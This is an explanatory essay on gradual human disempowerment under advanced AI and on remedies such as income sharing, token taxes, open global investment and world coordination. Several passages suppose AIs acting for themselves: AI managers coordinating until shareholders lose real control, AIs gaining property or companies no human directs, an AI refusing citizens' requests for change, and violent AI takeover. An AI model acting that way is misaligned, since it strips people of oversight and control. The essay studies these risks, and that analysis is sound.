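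AIs becoming far more powerful than people would not by itself prove that people had lost power. Bales makes this point in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* about AIs that actively seize power, and says that writers on the subject have neglected the step from AI gaining power to humans losing it. The total amount of power need not be fixed. A person with a capable AI lawyer might be able to do more than before, even if the AI could do more still.

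This is less comforting because people can hold formal power without real power. The British king still appoints the prime minister and signs every law, but he does not choose either. David Duvenaud told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but still mostly missed out on the huge new source of wealth it brought.

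A critic replied that British kings first lost power by force. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and his son James II lost the throne when he tried to rule against Parliament. Later monarchs gave way partly because they had seen what happened to kings who resisted. In the critic's view, this history is more like a violent AI takeover followed by peaceful surrenders than a gradual loss of power. Another critic noted that many aristocrats stayed rich as their class declined, so a group can lose relative power without its living standards falling.

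Retired people no longer work, but they have younger relatives, workers know that they will one day retire too, and the state still needs most other adults. If no human's work were needed, the law would depend more on whoever controlled its enforcement. Anyone who lost their savings or income might then have nothing, like a pensioner who loses a pension today, because they could not earn a living by working.

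People can lose the use of a legal right when nobody enforces it. Since 1870, the American constitution has forbidden states to deny anyone the vote because of race. But after Louisiana adopted new voting rules in 1898, the number of registered Black voters there fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 5,000 in 1900. Landowners still depended on Black workers, and Black citizens still had the constitutional right, but the federal government had stopped enforcing it.

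*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a sceptical set of notes, argues that the convincing versions of the scenario involve either AIs that do not do what people want or a few people who end up with most of the power. If the AIs obey, it is hard to see how the heads of governments and leading AI companies would lose control of them. Defenders of the original argument answer that a government's AI may serve the institution rather than the person nominally in charge, who would become a figurehead. The sceptic asked why leaders would not see this coming and change the AI's goals.

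That reply is more convincing about leaders than about everyone else. A president who can instruct an obedient AI has less need of civil servants, soldiers or taxpayers who might object. Most people could therefore lose their influence even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted. If the sceptic is right, the priority becomes preventing a few people from controlling the AIs that run the state.

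### Keeping decisions open to challenge

Letting a machine make a decision does not by itself disempower anyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) notes that people may still hold effective decision rights, be able to replace the system, and have institutions that can revise the arrangement. They are permanently disempowered only if they lose every realistic way to regain power.

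Australia's "robodebt" scheme shows both the value and the limits of a right to challenge decisions. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used an automated calculation that often got people's fortnightly income wrong, and demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients who did not owe it. Deanna Amato sued with the help of a legal aid organisation, and in 2019 the government conceded that her debt was unlawful. It later agreed to refund or cancel about 1.8 billion Australian dollars in debts. The challenge worked because she had a right to sue, lawyers who understood the calculation, and a court that could order a remedy, but it still took years.

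That kind of expertise could fade if people stopped using it. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes governments that keep moving analysts and money from long-term planning to the latest crisis, and then rely on AI because their own staff can no longer do the work. In a simulation of this, people's ability to govern fell past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years. Combining a formal right to contest decisions with a guaranteed minimum of attention for high-impact problems delayed this to 25 to 35 years but did not prevent it.

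The dates are weak evidence because they rest on assumptions about how a future government would behave. The mechanism is still plausible, and Sahoo proposes countering it with constitutionally protected budgets for long-term work and a rule that people must deliberate on the most important decisions themselves, even if AI would be faster. Nobody has tested whether such rules would survive competition with a government that didn't have them.

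### Securing rights before leverage is lost

Workers and voters can demand more while others still need them. They could use that time to obtain constitutional guarantees of the vote, an income and access to independent courts. They could also insist that many people, rather than one office, must approve any use of force by machines. That would preserve some of the protection that soldiers have provided in the past by refusing to fire.

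The evidence for acting early comes mostly from oil and diamond states. Norway and Botswana had elections before the money came, while Kuwait's rulers became financially independent before its merchants had secured a lasting share in government. But there are few such cases, and they differ in many other ways. Louisiana shows that a constitutional right alone is not enough. A guarantee is safer if several independent groups can enforce it and each would lose something if it lapsed. Citizens who own part of the AI economy might have such a stake.

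### AI representatives for citizens

The most hopeful reply to the argument is that everyone could have a capable AI that looks after their interests. The AI could read a thousand-page bill overnight, explain what its user would lose, and contact the representatives of others who would lose. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* expects people to use AI to help them deal with a gradual problem as it emerges. Kulveit and his co-authors also recommend developing AI delegates, but do not think they would be enough.

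Companies and governments would have AI representatives too, and could afford better ones. Today a person can sometimes outwit a large company, because the company also relies on human brains to think. A citizen with a cheap model might be unable to outwit a company that spent a million times as much on computing power. The company's AIs would also share one goal and all its information, while millions of personal AIs would have to reconcile the different wishes of their users.

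In an early experiment, Zhu and colleagues (2025, *The Automated but Risky Game*) had language models bargain over the prices of consumer products, and users with stronger models generally got better deals. This supports the worry about people having unequal AI representatives. Tessler and colleagues (2024) tested an AI that helped small groups in Britain find common ground on political questions. Participants preferred its summaries of their shared views to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. AI can therefore help people with different opinions to coordinate, at least when nobody involved is trying to exploit them.

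Under one online proposal, the government would give each citizen an equally powerful AI that adopted the citizen's values. These AIs would debate under fixed rules, like a parliament with one representative for each citizen. Equal computing power would stop rich people from buying better representation in the debate. But the government would run the system, and an AI built to obey the system's rules might refuse to help a citizen seek fundamental changes to the government. Independent organisations would need the power to inspect the AIs, and citizens would need the right to replace them.

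One critic argued that groups that want people to keep control might still persuade the public if they paid for only 1% of AI-written political content and their opponents paid for the other 99%, because there is a limit to how engaging any article or video can be, and people may prefer the side that defends their interests. But people would have to be able to find that content, and they might not if those groups' opponents also run the services that decide what everyone sees.

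## Who owns the machines, and how their income could be shared

People who lost their wages and, as a result, much of their political leverage could still live well if they received part of the income from the machines. Full automation could make that income enormous while leaving most people with almost no claim to it.

A hypothetical country of 100 million people produces $8 trillion a year, or $80,000 per person. Workers get 60% of this, an average of $48,000 per person, and the owners of capital get the rest. Then machines take over nearly all the work, output grows tenfold, and capital's share rises to 99%. Output per person is now $800,000, but wages average $8,000. If the poorer half of the population earns that average and owns 1% of the capital, its members receive another $15,840 each. Their total income is about $24,000 a year, half of what wages alone averaged before.

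A 5% tax on capital income would raise almost $4 trillion, enough to pay everyone $39,600 a year. A public fund that owned 10% of every company could pay the same if companies distributed half their profits. But the tax rate can be this low only because output has grown so much.

| Total output | Income going to capital | Payment per person from a 5% tax | Tax rate needed to pay everyone $40,000 |
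|---|---|---|---|
| $8 trillion (no growth) | $7.9 trillion | $3,960 | 51% |
| $16 trillion | $15.8 trillion | $7,920 | 25% |
| $80 trillion | $79.2 trillion | $39,600 | 5% |

Actual payments would be lower, because owners must spend some of the income on replacing machines, and chips can become obsolete within a few years. If digital minds could copy themselves freely, no tax rate could raise enough to pay each of them that much.

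With enough growth, even charity might be sufficient. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* describes a case in which American billionaires give 1% of their wealth to people abroad. Their wealth would have to double about 16 times for the gift to reach $500,000 per person on Earth. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, points out that if one person owned 1,000 galaxies and gave away just 0.1% of them, everyone alive could have ten solar systems. But he doubts that people should count on this, since nobody knows how donors would behave after such a change. People who depend on gifts also cannot compel donors to give.

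### Four ways to share the income

| Design | How it pays people | Who must agree | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | The government sends everyone an equal, regular payment from taxes | A legislature, again at each budget | A later government cuts it, or companies move their profits abroad |
| Capital endowment | Every citizen receives shares or money to invest | A legislature, usually once | People sell too early, invest badly or fall for fraud |
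| Public wealth fund | A state fund owns shares and pays out part of the returns | A legislature, and perhaps the courts if it takes the shares by law | Politicians spend the money or shield the fund's companies from competition |
| Profit-sharing commitment | AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extreme profits | Boards and investors | A company changes its promise, or a company that made none earns the profits |

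Critics of basic income usually worry that people will work less. Eva Vivalt and colleagues followed 1,000 low-income Americans who received $1,000 a month for three years, and found that the recipients worked one to two hours a week less than a comparison group. The lost work matters while the economy needs it, but it would hardly matter once machines did everything. Basic income would still have a political weakness, because people who own nothing would depend on each new government to renew their income.

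An endowment gives people property, which is harder to take back, but they may lose it. In 1992 Russia began giving its citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold their vouchers cheaply or handed them to funds that collapsed, and a small number of buyers built up large holdings. A law could forbid people to sell their shares, which would make the endowment work much like a public fund with individual accounts.

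The United States already has a small endowment scheme. Under a 2025 law, children born from 2025 to 2028 each receive $1,000 in an account that tracks American shares. If the shares return 5% a year after inflation, the $1,000 will grow to about $2,400 by the child's 18th birthday and will then earn about $120 a year.

Alaska's public fund has paid residents a yearly dividend from oil money since 1982, which is very popular. But when the state was short of money in 2016, the governor vetoed about half of that year's payment, and the state supreme court upheld the veto. A fund can therefore last for decades without guaranteeing anyone a particular income.

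Companies could commit to sharing their profits without waiting for a legislature. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford proposed a *windfall clause*, a binding promise to give away part of any profits that reached a substantial share of the world's output. Suppose the world produces $120 trillion a year and a company has promised to give away 20% of its profits above 1% of that, or $1.2 trillion. If it made $3 trillion in profit, it would owe $360 billion, or about $44 for each person on Earth. A company gives up little by making such a promise while profits on that scale seem unlikely, but it has much more reason to escape the promise when they arrive.

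OpenAI's history shows that a promise can change well before then. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money and promised anything above the caps to its nonprofit parent. In October 2025 it dropped the caps and gave the nonprofit a stake of about 26%, with a right to more shares if their price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The stake may be worth more than the old promise if OpenAI is moderately successful, but it gives the nonprofit a much smaller share in the case the caps were meant for, which is extreme success.

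### What governments had proposed by late 2026

No national government appears to have adopted a payment to citizens from AI income. The most ambitious formal proposal is the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026. It would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on the largest AI companies. According to Fortune (2026), it would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. Large companies with other businesses would have to separate their AI business from the rest.

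In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders estimates that a 5% annual payment from the fund would give everyone in America more than $1,000. That is $350 billion divided among roughly 340 million people. If the companies paid no dividends, the fund would have to sell shares each year to make the payment. If the shares lost half their value, a 5% payment would fall to about $500 per person. The senator's office says that companies, not the government, would bear any losses, but this describes only the government's position, since it would have paid nothing for its shares.

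The fund would also have power over the companies, since its seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, could use its votes to block decisions they thought harmful. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that the government would gain an incentive to make sure these companies never fail. That incentive would be stronger if voters came to rely on the payment, because any rule that lowered AI profits would also lower their income.

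The bill had little prospect of passing soon. Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* reports that the Senate sent it to the Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. The Congressional Research Service warned in an August report, *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms*, that companies or their shareholders might challenge the bill as unconstitutional.

President Trump has also considered giving Americans shares in AI companies, though no legal mechanism for this existed when Stan (2026) described the idea in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*. The government had already taken stakes in Intel and several mining firms, but CFA Institute's *How US State Capital Is Reshaping Strategic Supply Chains* (2026) explains these as a way to secure supplies of chips and minerals.

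Abdullahi (2026) reported in July that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government a 5% stake in the company (*OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). At a valuation of $850 billion, the stake would be worth $42.5 billion, and a 5% annual return on it would give each American about $6 a year. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says he wants Americans to share in AI's gains, but speakers in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* suggest that he may also want government contracts or Trump's goodwill. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies are seeking insurance against regulation.

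In South Korea, the president's policy chief, Kim Yong-beom, proposed a "citizen dividend" in May. Bloomberg Tax's *Korea Roils Market by Floating ‘Citizen Dividend’ From AI* (2026) reports that the main share index fell by as much as 5.1% that day, then recovered some of the loss after he explained that he meant to use extra tax revenue from the AI boom. The presidential office called the proposal his personal view, according to Financial News' *Kim Yong-beom Calls for Sharing AI Gains Through a Universal Citizen Dividend* (2026). In Britain, MP Liam Byrne called for a national AI dividend fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (August 2026), but his proposal is not government policy.

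### A tax on tokens

Profits are hard to tax because an international company can often record them in a country with low rates. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes taxing the use of AI instead. A *token* is a small unit of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads or produces, and companies already charge by the token. With a 10% token tax, an AI company would owe 10 cents on each dollar it billed. The money would go to the country where the customer is, so Argentina could collect tax when its residents used an American model.

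The AI company would owe the tax, but the cloud company whose computers run the model would count the tokens and report the total to the government. This division matters because the AI company could understate the number, for example by leaving out the hidden text that a model produces while it reasons. Irwin and his co-authors suggest three checks:

- The cloud company tries to verify the count without seeing inside the model.
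- If that fails, it charges a standard amount based on average use of that type of model.
- As a last resort, the AI company must show auditors how the model produced its text.

They admit that researchers have not yet made the first two work. For now, a government would have to rely on inspections that expose trade secrets.

They want the tax passed before governments come to depend on AI income and lose their reason to look after citizens. Passing it early would not be enough, though, because revenue from a token tax is also AI income. A government that depended on it could have as little reason to look after its citizens as one that depends on oil. The law would also have to guarantee citizens a share of the money and let them enforce that guarantee.

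One economic objection is that customers might end up paying. If a $20 subscription rose to $22, users would in effect fund part of their own dividend, and those who could barely afford the service might lose it. The higher price would also cause a *deadweight loss*, a benefit that disappears without anyone receiving it. Someone who values the subscription at $21 would buy it for $20 but not for $22, so they would lose $1 of benefit and the government would collect nothing from them.

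High taxes may also discourage investment or lead companies to move. The tax proposed by Irwin and his co-authors would exempt small companies, and it could be passed into law early but take effect only once AI profits were very large. Other countries might face pressure from the United States, which threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services. Irwin and his co-authors therefore propose that groups of countries act together.

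A larger gap comes from taxing only final customers. The insurer in the earlier example could replace all its claims checkers with AI and pay no token tax, because it uses the AI to produce something else. Economists often recommend such exemptions, since a tax on every stage of production builds up and distorts how firms make things. But this exemption would leave much of the automation that replaces workers untaxed. A general sales tax would apply to the insurer's customers, and nobody would have to count tokens. Even without the exemption, companies that ran their own copies of a free model would be hard to tax, since no cloud company would see their use.

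Some prefer a tax on computing operations, which may be easier to measure. Irwin and his co-authors reply that if engineers halved the operations needed to write a web page, the tax would halve even though the page was worth just as much. Their own tax has a similar weakness because it is a percentage of the bill. If competition halved the price of tokens, the tax revenue from the same page would also halve.

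The proposed token tax is also meant for an economy in which people are still the main consumers. It draws on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, who expect governments to need taxes on AI capital once AIs consume much of what the economy produces. Bostrom's scenario is set in that later stage, so a token tax could at most help people through the transition.

### Bostrom's open global investment model

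In a 2025 paper, Bostrom asks who should own AGI while companies are still building it. In his *open global investment* model, people and governments around the world can buy shares in the companies that develop AGI. The host country, probably the United States, sets safety rules and promises not to seize the companies. The companies adopt stronger internal checks than usual, and governments add international agreements where they can.

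He illustrates it with a single company, though he takes no position on whether one or several would be better. Ordinary shares might carry one vote and others ten or a thousand. Anyone could buy ordinary shares, but shares with more votes might be reserved for founders or for citizens of countries that had agreed to rules for responsible AI. No single foreign country could own more than perhaps 20% of the company. The board would meet more often and have its own resources for oversight. The host government could still ban an unsafe product or halt the development of more advanced models.

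Investors would need to believe that the government would not take the company once it became immensely valuable. Bostrom suggests laws and treaties against nationalisation and punitive taxes, and placing some data centres abroad. Foreign governments could also hold digital keys. Suppose nine countries have one each, and the data centres run only while at least four send a regular signal. At least six countries would then have to stay silent to stop the machines.

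He gives three reasons for this approach. Property law is old and well tested, whereas a new institution might fail under pressure. Wide ownership would give powerful people in many countries a personal interest in defending it, and rival states less reason to race or resort to sabotage. The approach could also start soon, because large technology companies already sell shares to the public.

Bostrom compares the model with three others that people have proposed for AGI.

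| Alternative | How it would work | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | One government builds AGI in a national project | Secrets are easier to protect | It needs huge public funding, excludes other countries and may concentrate power |
| CERN | Governments run a joint laboratory, as they do for particle physics | It is fairer to other countries | It may be slow, and staff from many countries make secrets harder to protect |
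| Intelsat | Governments invest in a joint enterprise, as they did for communications satellites | It may seem more legitimate, and foreign members might avoid American tax | It needs a treaty and public money, and leaves out private investors |

The first entry in favour is *Open Global Investment* (Algon, 2025), which adds Algon's judgements to Bostrom's. Bostrom recalls, on the concentration of power, that Harry Truman did not know about the Manhattan Project as vice president. Intelsat gave members votes roughly in proportion to their investment and use, but the Soviet Union still built a rival system. None of these models, including Bostrom's, would prevent competing AGI projects without further agreements.

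### What critics say about open investment

One of the three kinds of criticism Algon describes is doubt that governments would keep their promises. China restricts foreign investment, and even the United States might not be able to bind its future leaders. Bostrom answers that this affects how likely the model is to happen, not whether it would be good, and that foreigners still buy American bonds. This answer is weaker than it looks, because the model is supposed to depend on investors' confidence, and bondholders' confidence has not yet been tested with an asset as tempting as AGI.

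Others say that the model would change too little, since it would not by itself control a rogue AI, prevent misuse or bring about a pause. Bostrom replies that governments can add safety rules, but agrees that a pause would need a different proposal. Wei Dai objects that founders and early investors would grow rich by increasing the risk of catastrophe. Bostrom would rather criticize such people morally than punish them for following the existing rules. He accepts higher taxes, as long as they do not approach 100%.

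People with nothing to invest are the hardest case for share ownership. Bostrom admits that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but asks what the realistic alternative is. An American national project would exclude the 95.8% of the world's population who aren't American. He compares the two kinds of ownership using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. If all Americans owned equal parts of a national project and foreigners owned none, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's shareholdings, which is slightly less unequal.

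Which arrangement is better depends on the person. A saver in Brazil would do better under open investment, but an American with no shares would do better under a national project that actually paid everyone equally. A poor farmer in Malawi would get nothing directly from either. Bostrom suggests that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for such people, and notes that many countries would tax the profits. Somebody would still have to pay for the shares, and their price would already reflect the profits investors expected. Late buyers would make exceptional gains only if AGI turned out to be more profitable than investors had expected.

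Protection against expropriation could also make income harder to share. A government that had promised not to impose special taxes on AI companies could hardly take half their shares, as Sanders proposes, though it could still levy ordinary taxes. Open investment therefore works best alongside a tax system that already redistributes generously, and a government that wants a public stake should take or buy it before making the promise.

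Bostrom intends the model for the period before full superintelligence. It could reduce conflict during that period and leave wealth more widely spread when superintelligence arrives. But if many companies remain, they will still compete, and investors may prefer the ones that spend least on anything but growth.

### Whether owning capital protects people

Shareholders, pensioners and citizens with a public fund would all rely on ownership for their security. Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, argues that ownership might not protect them, even if people own everything at the start and the transition is peaceful. Like Duvenaud, he points to the decline of the landed aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution.

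He thinks the aristocrats' problem was that their wealth was in land, while growth came from new kinds of capital, such as factories and railways. Modern investors can spread their money across an index fund, but such a fund mostly holds companies that are already large, and the fastest growth may come from new firms that need little outside money. Owners also couldn't charge those firms for everything they gained from using capital, because nobody can predict how valuable a new technology will be, so some of the gain would always go to newcomers.

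Small reductions in the original owners' share of all wealth add up. The table assumes that this share falls by a fixed fraction each time the economy doubles.

| Fraction lost at each doubling | Owners' share after ten doublings | Owners' wealth compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 926 times as much |
| 10% | 35% | 357 times as much |
| 50% | 0.1% | the same |

Millidge guesses that established owners capture less than half of the value in today's economy, so the bottom row is closer to his view than the top one. But he expects human living standards to rise a great deal while the human share of wealth shrinks.

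He adds that shareholders may lose control before they lose their wealth. Managers already know far more about a company than its investors do, and AI managers would be faster and could coordinate with one another. People might keep their shares and votes but understand little of what they owned.

Several readers challenged *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* in its online discussion. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others replied that this average leaves out the families that lost everything to revolution, conquest or land reform. Nobles made up about 2% of Europe's population in the 18th century, and far fewer people with noble ancestry live on land rents today.

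A stronger reply is that people would keep most of their capital if they could build AIs that were both competitive and loyal. Aristocrats would not have fallen behind if they had owned 90% of the capital and 90% of industrialists and workers had been devoted to enriching them. Loyal AIs could find the new industries, manage the companies and explain to their owners what was happening. Millidge's argument therefore depends on many AIs acting for themselves.

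It also matters who gets the wealth that old owners lose. The industrialists who overtook the aristocrats were human, and the law let them own factories. AIs cannot legally own property today, as another reader noted, so for now any wealth that old owners lose goes to other people. Humanity as a whole would lose its share only if AIs gained property rights or controlled companies that no human effectively directed. But even if AIs own nothing, an ordinary saver can fall far behind human founders.

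Other writers fear that ownership will keep the rich permanently ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes an argument that once AI does all the work, including starting companies, nobody can move up through talent or effort. If everyone also has equally good AI advice, all investments grow at about the same rate, and whoever is ahead when automation is complete stays ahead. This contradicts Millidge's forecast for existing owners, but people who own nothing would gain little under either forecast, so they have reason to want shares early and not to depend on shares alone.

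Some people do not think a shrinking human share would be bad. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* uses Millidge's comparison to describe a future in which people and AIs share power peacefully. One reader of Millidge's essay suggested that people might come to see capable AIs as persons who, like children, deserve a share of the future. Another asked whether the AIs would care about people in return. Bostrom would also want to know whether those AIs were conscious.

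Millidge proposes preventing AIs from becoming independent economic agents. People could use AI for limited tasks, but nobody could build systems that copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs without human direction. He thinks building such systems would bring little profit. A reader disagreed, arguing that an employee who can pursue a long-term goal is worth more than one who needs constant instructions, and that the same is probably true of an AI. If so, a country that enforced the ban alone would lose income to the others.

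## Whether the world could coordinate to limit competition

A country that taxes machines heavily, limits copying or bans self-supporting AIs may lose business to countries that do none of these things. As a remedy, Bostrom's 2004 paper proposes changing what competition rewards, and doing so everywhere at once.

Some people might feel that minds that win a contest deserve the world's resources because they are fitter. Bostrom answers that if a plague killed every mammal, the germ would be fitter than its victims, but that would not make the outcome good.

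### Changing what competition rewards

Bostrom calls it "a non-starter" to try to stop harmful kinds of mind from ever appearing. Careful checking could eliminate copying errors, but new kinds of mind would also arise as minds combined modules, added abilities, learned and matured. To prevent that, a society might have to ban all experiment and change. Some people alive today would also copy themselves freely if they could, and he sees no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population. He would still support laws against specific dangers, such as powerful AIs whose goals are hostile to human values.

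Bostrom prefers to change the *fitness function*, the rule that determines which kinds of agent multiply. This rule depends partly on nature and partly on institutions. For example, honest traders do well in a society with reliable courts, while good fighters do well in one run by warlords. Bostrom wants laws that leave eudaemonic minds at least one niche where they outcompete their rivals. Other minds could keep the remaining niches, since many of those minds would be harmless or useful. Robots that owned property but felt nothing might reduce the eudaemonic minds' share of the world's wealth while increasing the amount of wealth the eudaemonic minds had.

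The crudest such law would ban outsourcing, but that would be expensive because outsourcing is the most efficient way to do many jobs in Bostrom's scenario. He would rather tax it and use the money to subsidise eudaemonic minds. In the earlier example, a complete mind costs $1,000 a year to run and one that rents most of its abilities costs $460. If a tenth of all minds were complete, a tax of $54 on each of the others would pay for a subsidy of $486 to each complete mind, and both kinds would cost $514. If complete minds grew to half the population, the tax would have to rise to $270 to keep the costs equal. Firms would still outsource wherever it saved them more than the tax.

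The tax office would need to know which minds deserved the subsidy, but nobody has a reliable test for consciousness. Firms would also have a strong reason to build cheap minds that passed whatever test the law adopted.

### Why a free market might not be enough

If people value eudaemonic lives, they might simply pay for them. Governments don't usually tax investment to make people enjoy themselves more. Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that private spending would be enough.

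Property rights may fail. Powerful minds could rob eudaemonic ones openly, or persuade governments to pass laws in their favour. Eudaemonic minds could try to rob them in return, but because they are less productive, they would probably lose more than they took. Even perfect courts would not protect the unclaimed resources of space, which would go to whoever arrived first.

Values may also drift. If 0.1% of eudaemonic minds lost their taste for such a life in each generation, and no other minds acquired it, half would have lost it after about 690 generations. Bostrom suggests that a mind could protect itself with a safety pact. Before adding a new ability, it would authorise a trusted friend, or a copy of itself, to reverse the change if its earlier self would have disapproved.

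The last reason is the *free-rider problem*, in which people leave others to pay for something that benefits everyone. Suppose a million people want eudaemonic minds to exist in the distant future, and each dollar in a conservation fund is worth $3 to them as a group. A donor gets back only $0.000003 in benefit from each dollar they give. So nobody gives, although everyone would gain if each person gave a dollar.

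This problem mainly affects the distant future. A person who loves music will pay for their own concerts even if no one else does. Theft and drift matter more for people who want to live such a life themselves.

### The argument for a singleton

A government that adopted Bostrom's tax would stop harmful selection among its own minds, but its country would still compete with others. If a tenth of its minds were complete, it would spend an average of $514 on each mind, while a rival without the policy would spend $460 and could run almost 12% more minds for the same money. If the rival's economy grew by 5% a year and the first country's by 4%, the ratio of the rival's economy to the other would rise by a factor of 2.6 in a century and about 120 in five centuries. Economies of digital minds could grow much faster, so the same change might take only a few years.

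Bostrom's argument has four steps:

1. Protecting eudaemonic minds costs output.
2. Powers that produce less eventually shrink in importance, disappear or copy their rivals.
3. A power with rivals therefore cannot protect eudaemonic minds in the long run.
4. Only a power without rivals, a singleton, can.

If good values are almost no disadvantage in competition, as Shulman argues, the first step fails. The second fails if a poor country can defend itself against a rich one. But agreement among many countries would not refute the conclusion, because Bostrom counts a stable alliance of leading powers as a singleton. He also allows for a singleton that interferes very little in people's lives and permits experiments, since it could step in if an experiment went wrong.

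Bostrom describes one way eudaemonic minds might survive even if nobody planned a singleton. When two species compete for the same niche, the less efficient one usually dies out. But advanced minds could form alliances, and some might let others inspect them to prove that they would never leave their alliance. As war approached, each coalition would try to recruit uncommitted minds, and some eudaemonic minds might join the winning side. Their allies could not abandon them afterwards, so they would be permanently safe.

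Bostrom calls this a detour because the winning alliance would itself be a singleton, and the world could have created one without the weapons, the deaths and the risk that somebody would use a doomsday device. The alliance would also have to control evolution among its own members, or a new type of mind could eventually overthrow it.

A singleton that spread through space would need a way to govern colonies it could not reach quickly. Bostrom suggests giving every colonist a basic desire to obey the singleton's fundamental laws, one of which would require colonists to give their successors the same desire. The singleton could delay settlement until it knew how to do this reliably.

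### The danger of permanent tyranny

Bostrom admits that a singleton could become a permanent tyranny. Because it has no rivals, such a government can protect music and leisure without being outcompeted, but it can also be cruel or incompetent without being punished for it.

Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan on why such a regime could last. Its rulers would have no better-run country to learn from, and they could let the economy stagnate without falling behind. They could follow the rule "Avoid all change", which is easier than working out which changes are dangerous. Past dictatorships have often ended when they lost a war, when their people saw that neighbours lived better, or when an ageing leader died. A world government would have no neighbours, and medicine that stopped ageing might keep its leader from dying of old age. AIs with stable goals could preserve a tyrant's values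 just as they could a free society's.

Assadi also cites Hanson's worry that a government without competitors would slowly decay, as old companies and software often do. Decay would limit a tyranny, but it would also end the protection from competition that a good singleton provides, and the competition could then start again.

Even a singleton with narrow aims, which would seem safer, can need broad powers. To enforce a limit on copying minds, for example, officials would have to inspect private computers worldwide. Much would depend on who controlled the inspectors and whether citizens could challenge them.

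### Three conditions, any of which might be enough

Assadi uses the term *evolutionary future* for a future that competition shapes into something almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Farmers got more food from an area of land than hunter-gatherers did, so their numbers grew and they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, although early farmers were worse nourished and suffered more disease. Nobody chose this outcome for humanity or could have organised the world to prevent it.

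He names three conditions that could let people choose next time:

- A world government could ban practices that bring an advantage but that people do not want.
- Strong multilateral coordination could let separate powers agree to avoid those practices and enforce the agreement among themselves.
- A strong defensive advantage could let each community ignore its competitors, because they could not take what it had.

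If an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions are missing, its probability is at least the probability that all three are missing:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Assadi gives no probabilities of his own. The table shows what three sets of beliefs would imply.

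| Beliefs | No world government | No strong coordination | No strong defensive advantage | Minimum probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middling doubt about everything | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 21% |
| Little faith in institutions | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 43% |
| Little faith in institutions, great faith in defence | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 4% |

The result is a lower bound because it leaves out cases in which at least one condition holds but competition prevails anyway. For example, a world government might fail to act, or might break up after a million years. In the first row, the probability that at least one condition holds is 79%. If competition still prevailed in a tenth of those cases, the total probability of competition prevailing would be about 29%.

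Assadi concludes that dismissing an evolutionary future requires very confident beliefs. Several moderately confident beliefs can also make its minimum probability small. Someone who gave each condition a 79% chance of holding if the earlier ones failed would get a minimum below 1%, though the true probability could be much higher.

The bound also depends on assuming that competition must win when all three conditions are missing. If there were a 30% chance that people's values would survive open competition, the 21% would fall to about 15%. Assadi adds that anyone who expects extinction or an AI takeover to come first should also lower the figure. A 20% chance of that would reduce 21% to about 17%. An evolutionary future need not be bad, so none of these numbers is the probability of Bostrom's dystopia.

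World government is the condition with the least precedent. Bostrom points to a long trend towards larger political units. Assadi sees the same trend, from small bands to empires to a few superpowers, but notes that no state has ever ruled everyone. He thinks elites might merge gradually, or a new ideology might unite people as unexpectedly as Islam united the Middle East after 600 AD.

One country might also conquer the rest after a burst of growth. By Assadi's figures, the Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to 15%, and he suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15% to, say, 95%. That would be a larger jump than Britain's, because Britain's output grew about 17-fold relative to the rest of the world's, and the same gain would take a country from 15% to about 76%.

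Defensive advantage has some precedent on a small scale. The Andaman Islanders kept their way of life long after farmers had taken over the mainland, because they were hard to reach by sea. In a modern example, Assadi puts North Korea's economy at about a twentieth of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery within range of Seoul give it far more influence than its economy alone would. So a country can fall far behind and still keep its own system, contrary to the second step of Bostrom's argument. That protection would end if a rival learned to block the weapons. Distance might protect settlements in space better, but people would first have to get through the period when everyone lives within easy reach of everyone else.

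### A fishery and the ozone layer

Assadi's best small-scale example of coordination without a government comes from the political economist Elinor Ostrom. In the 1970s, fishers at Alanya in Turkey risked overfishing their waters. They limited the number of licences and divided the area into numbered spots, far enough apart that boats did not interfere with one another. Each licensed fisher drew a spot by lot and moved one place along every day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. The fishers enforced the rules themselves.

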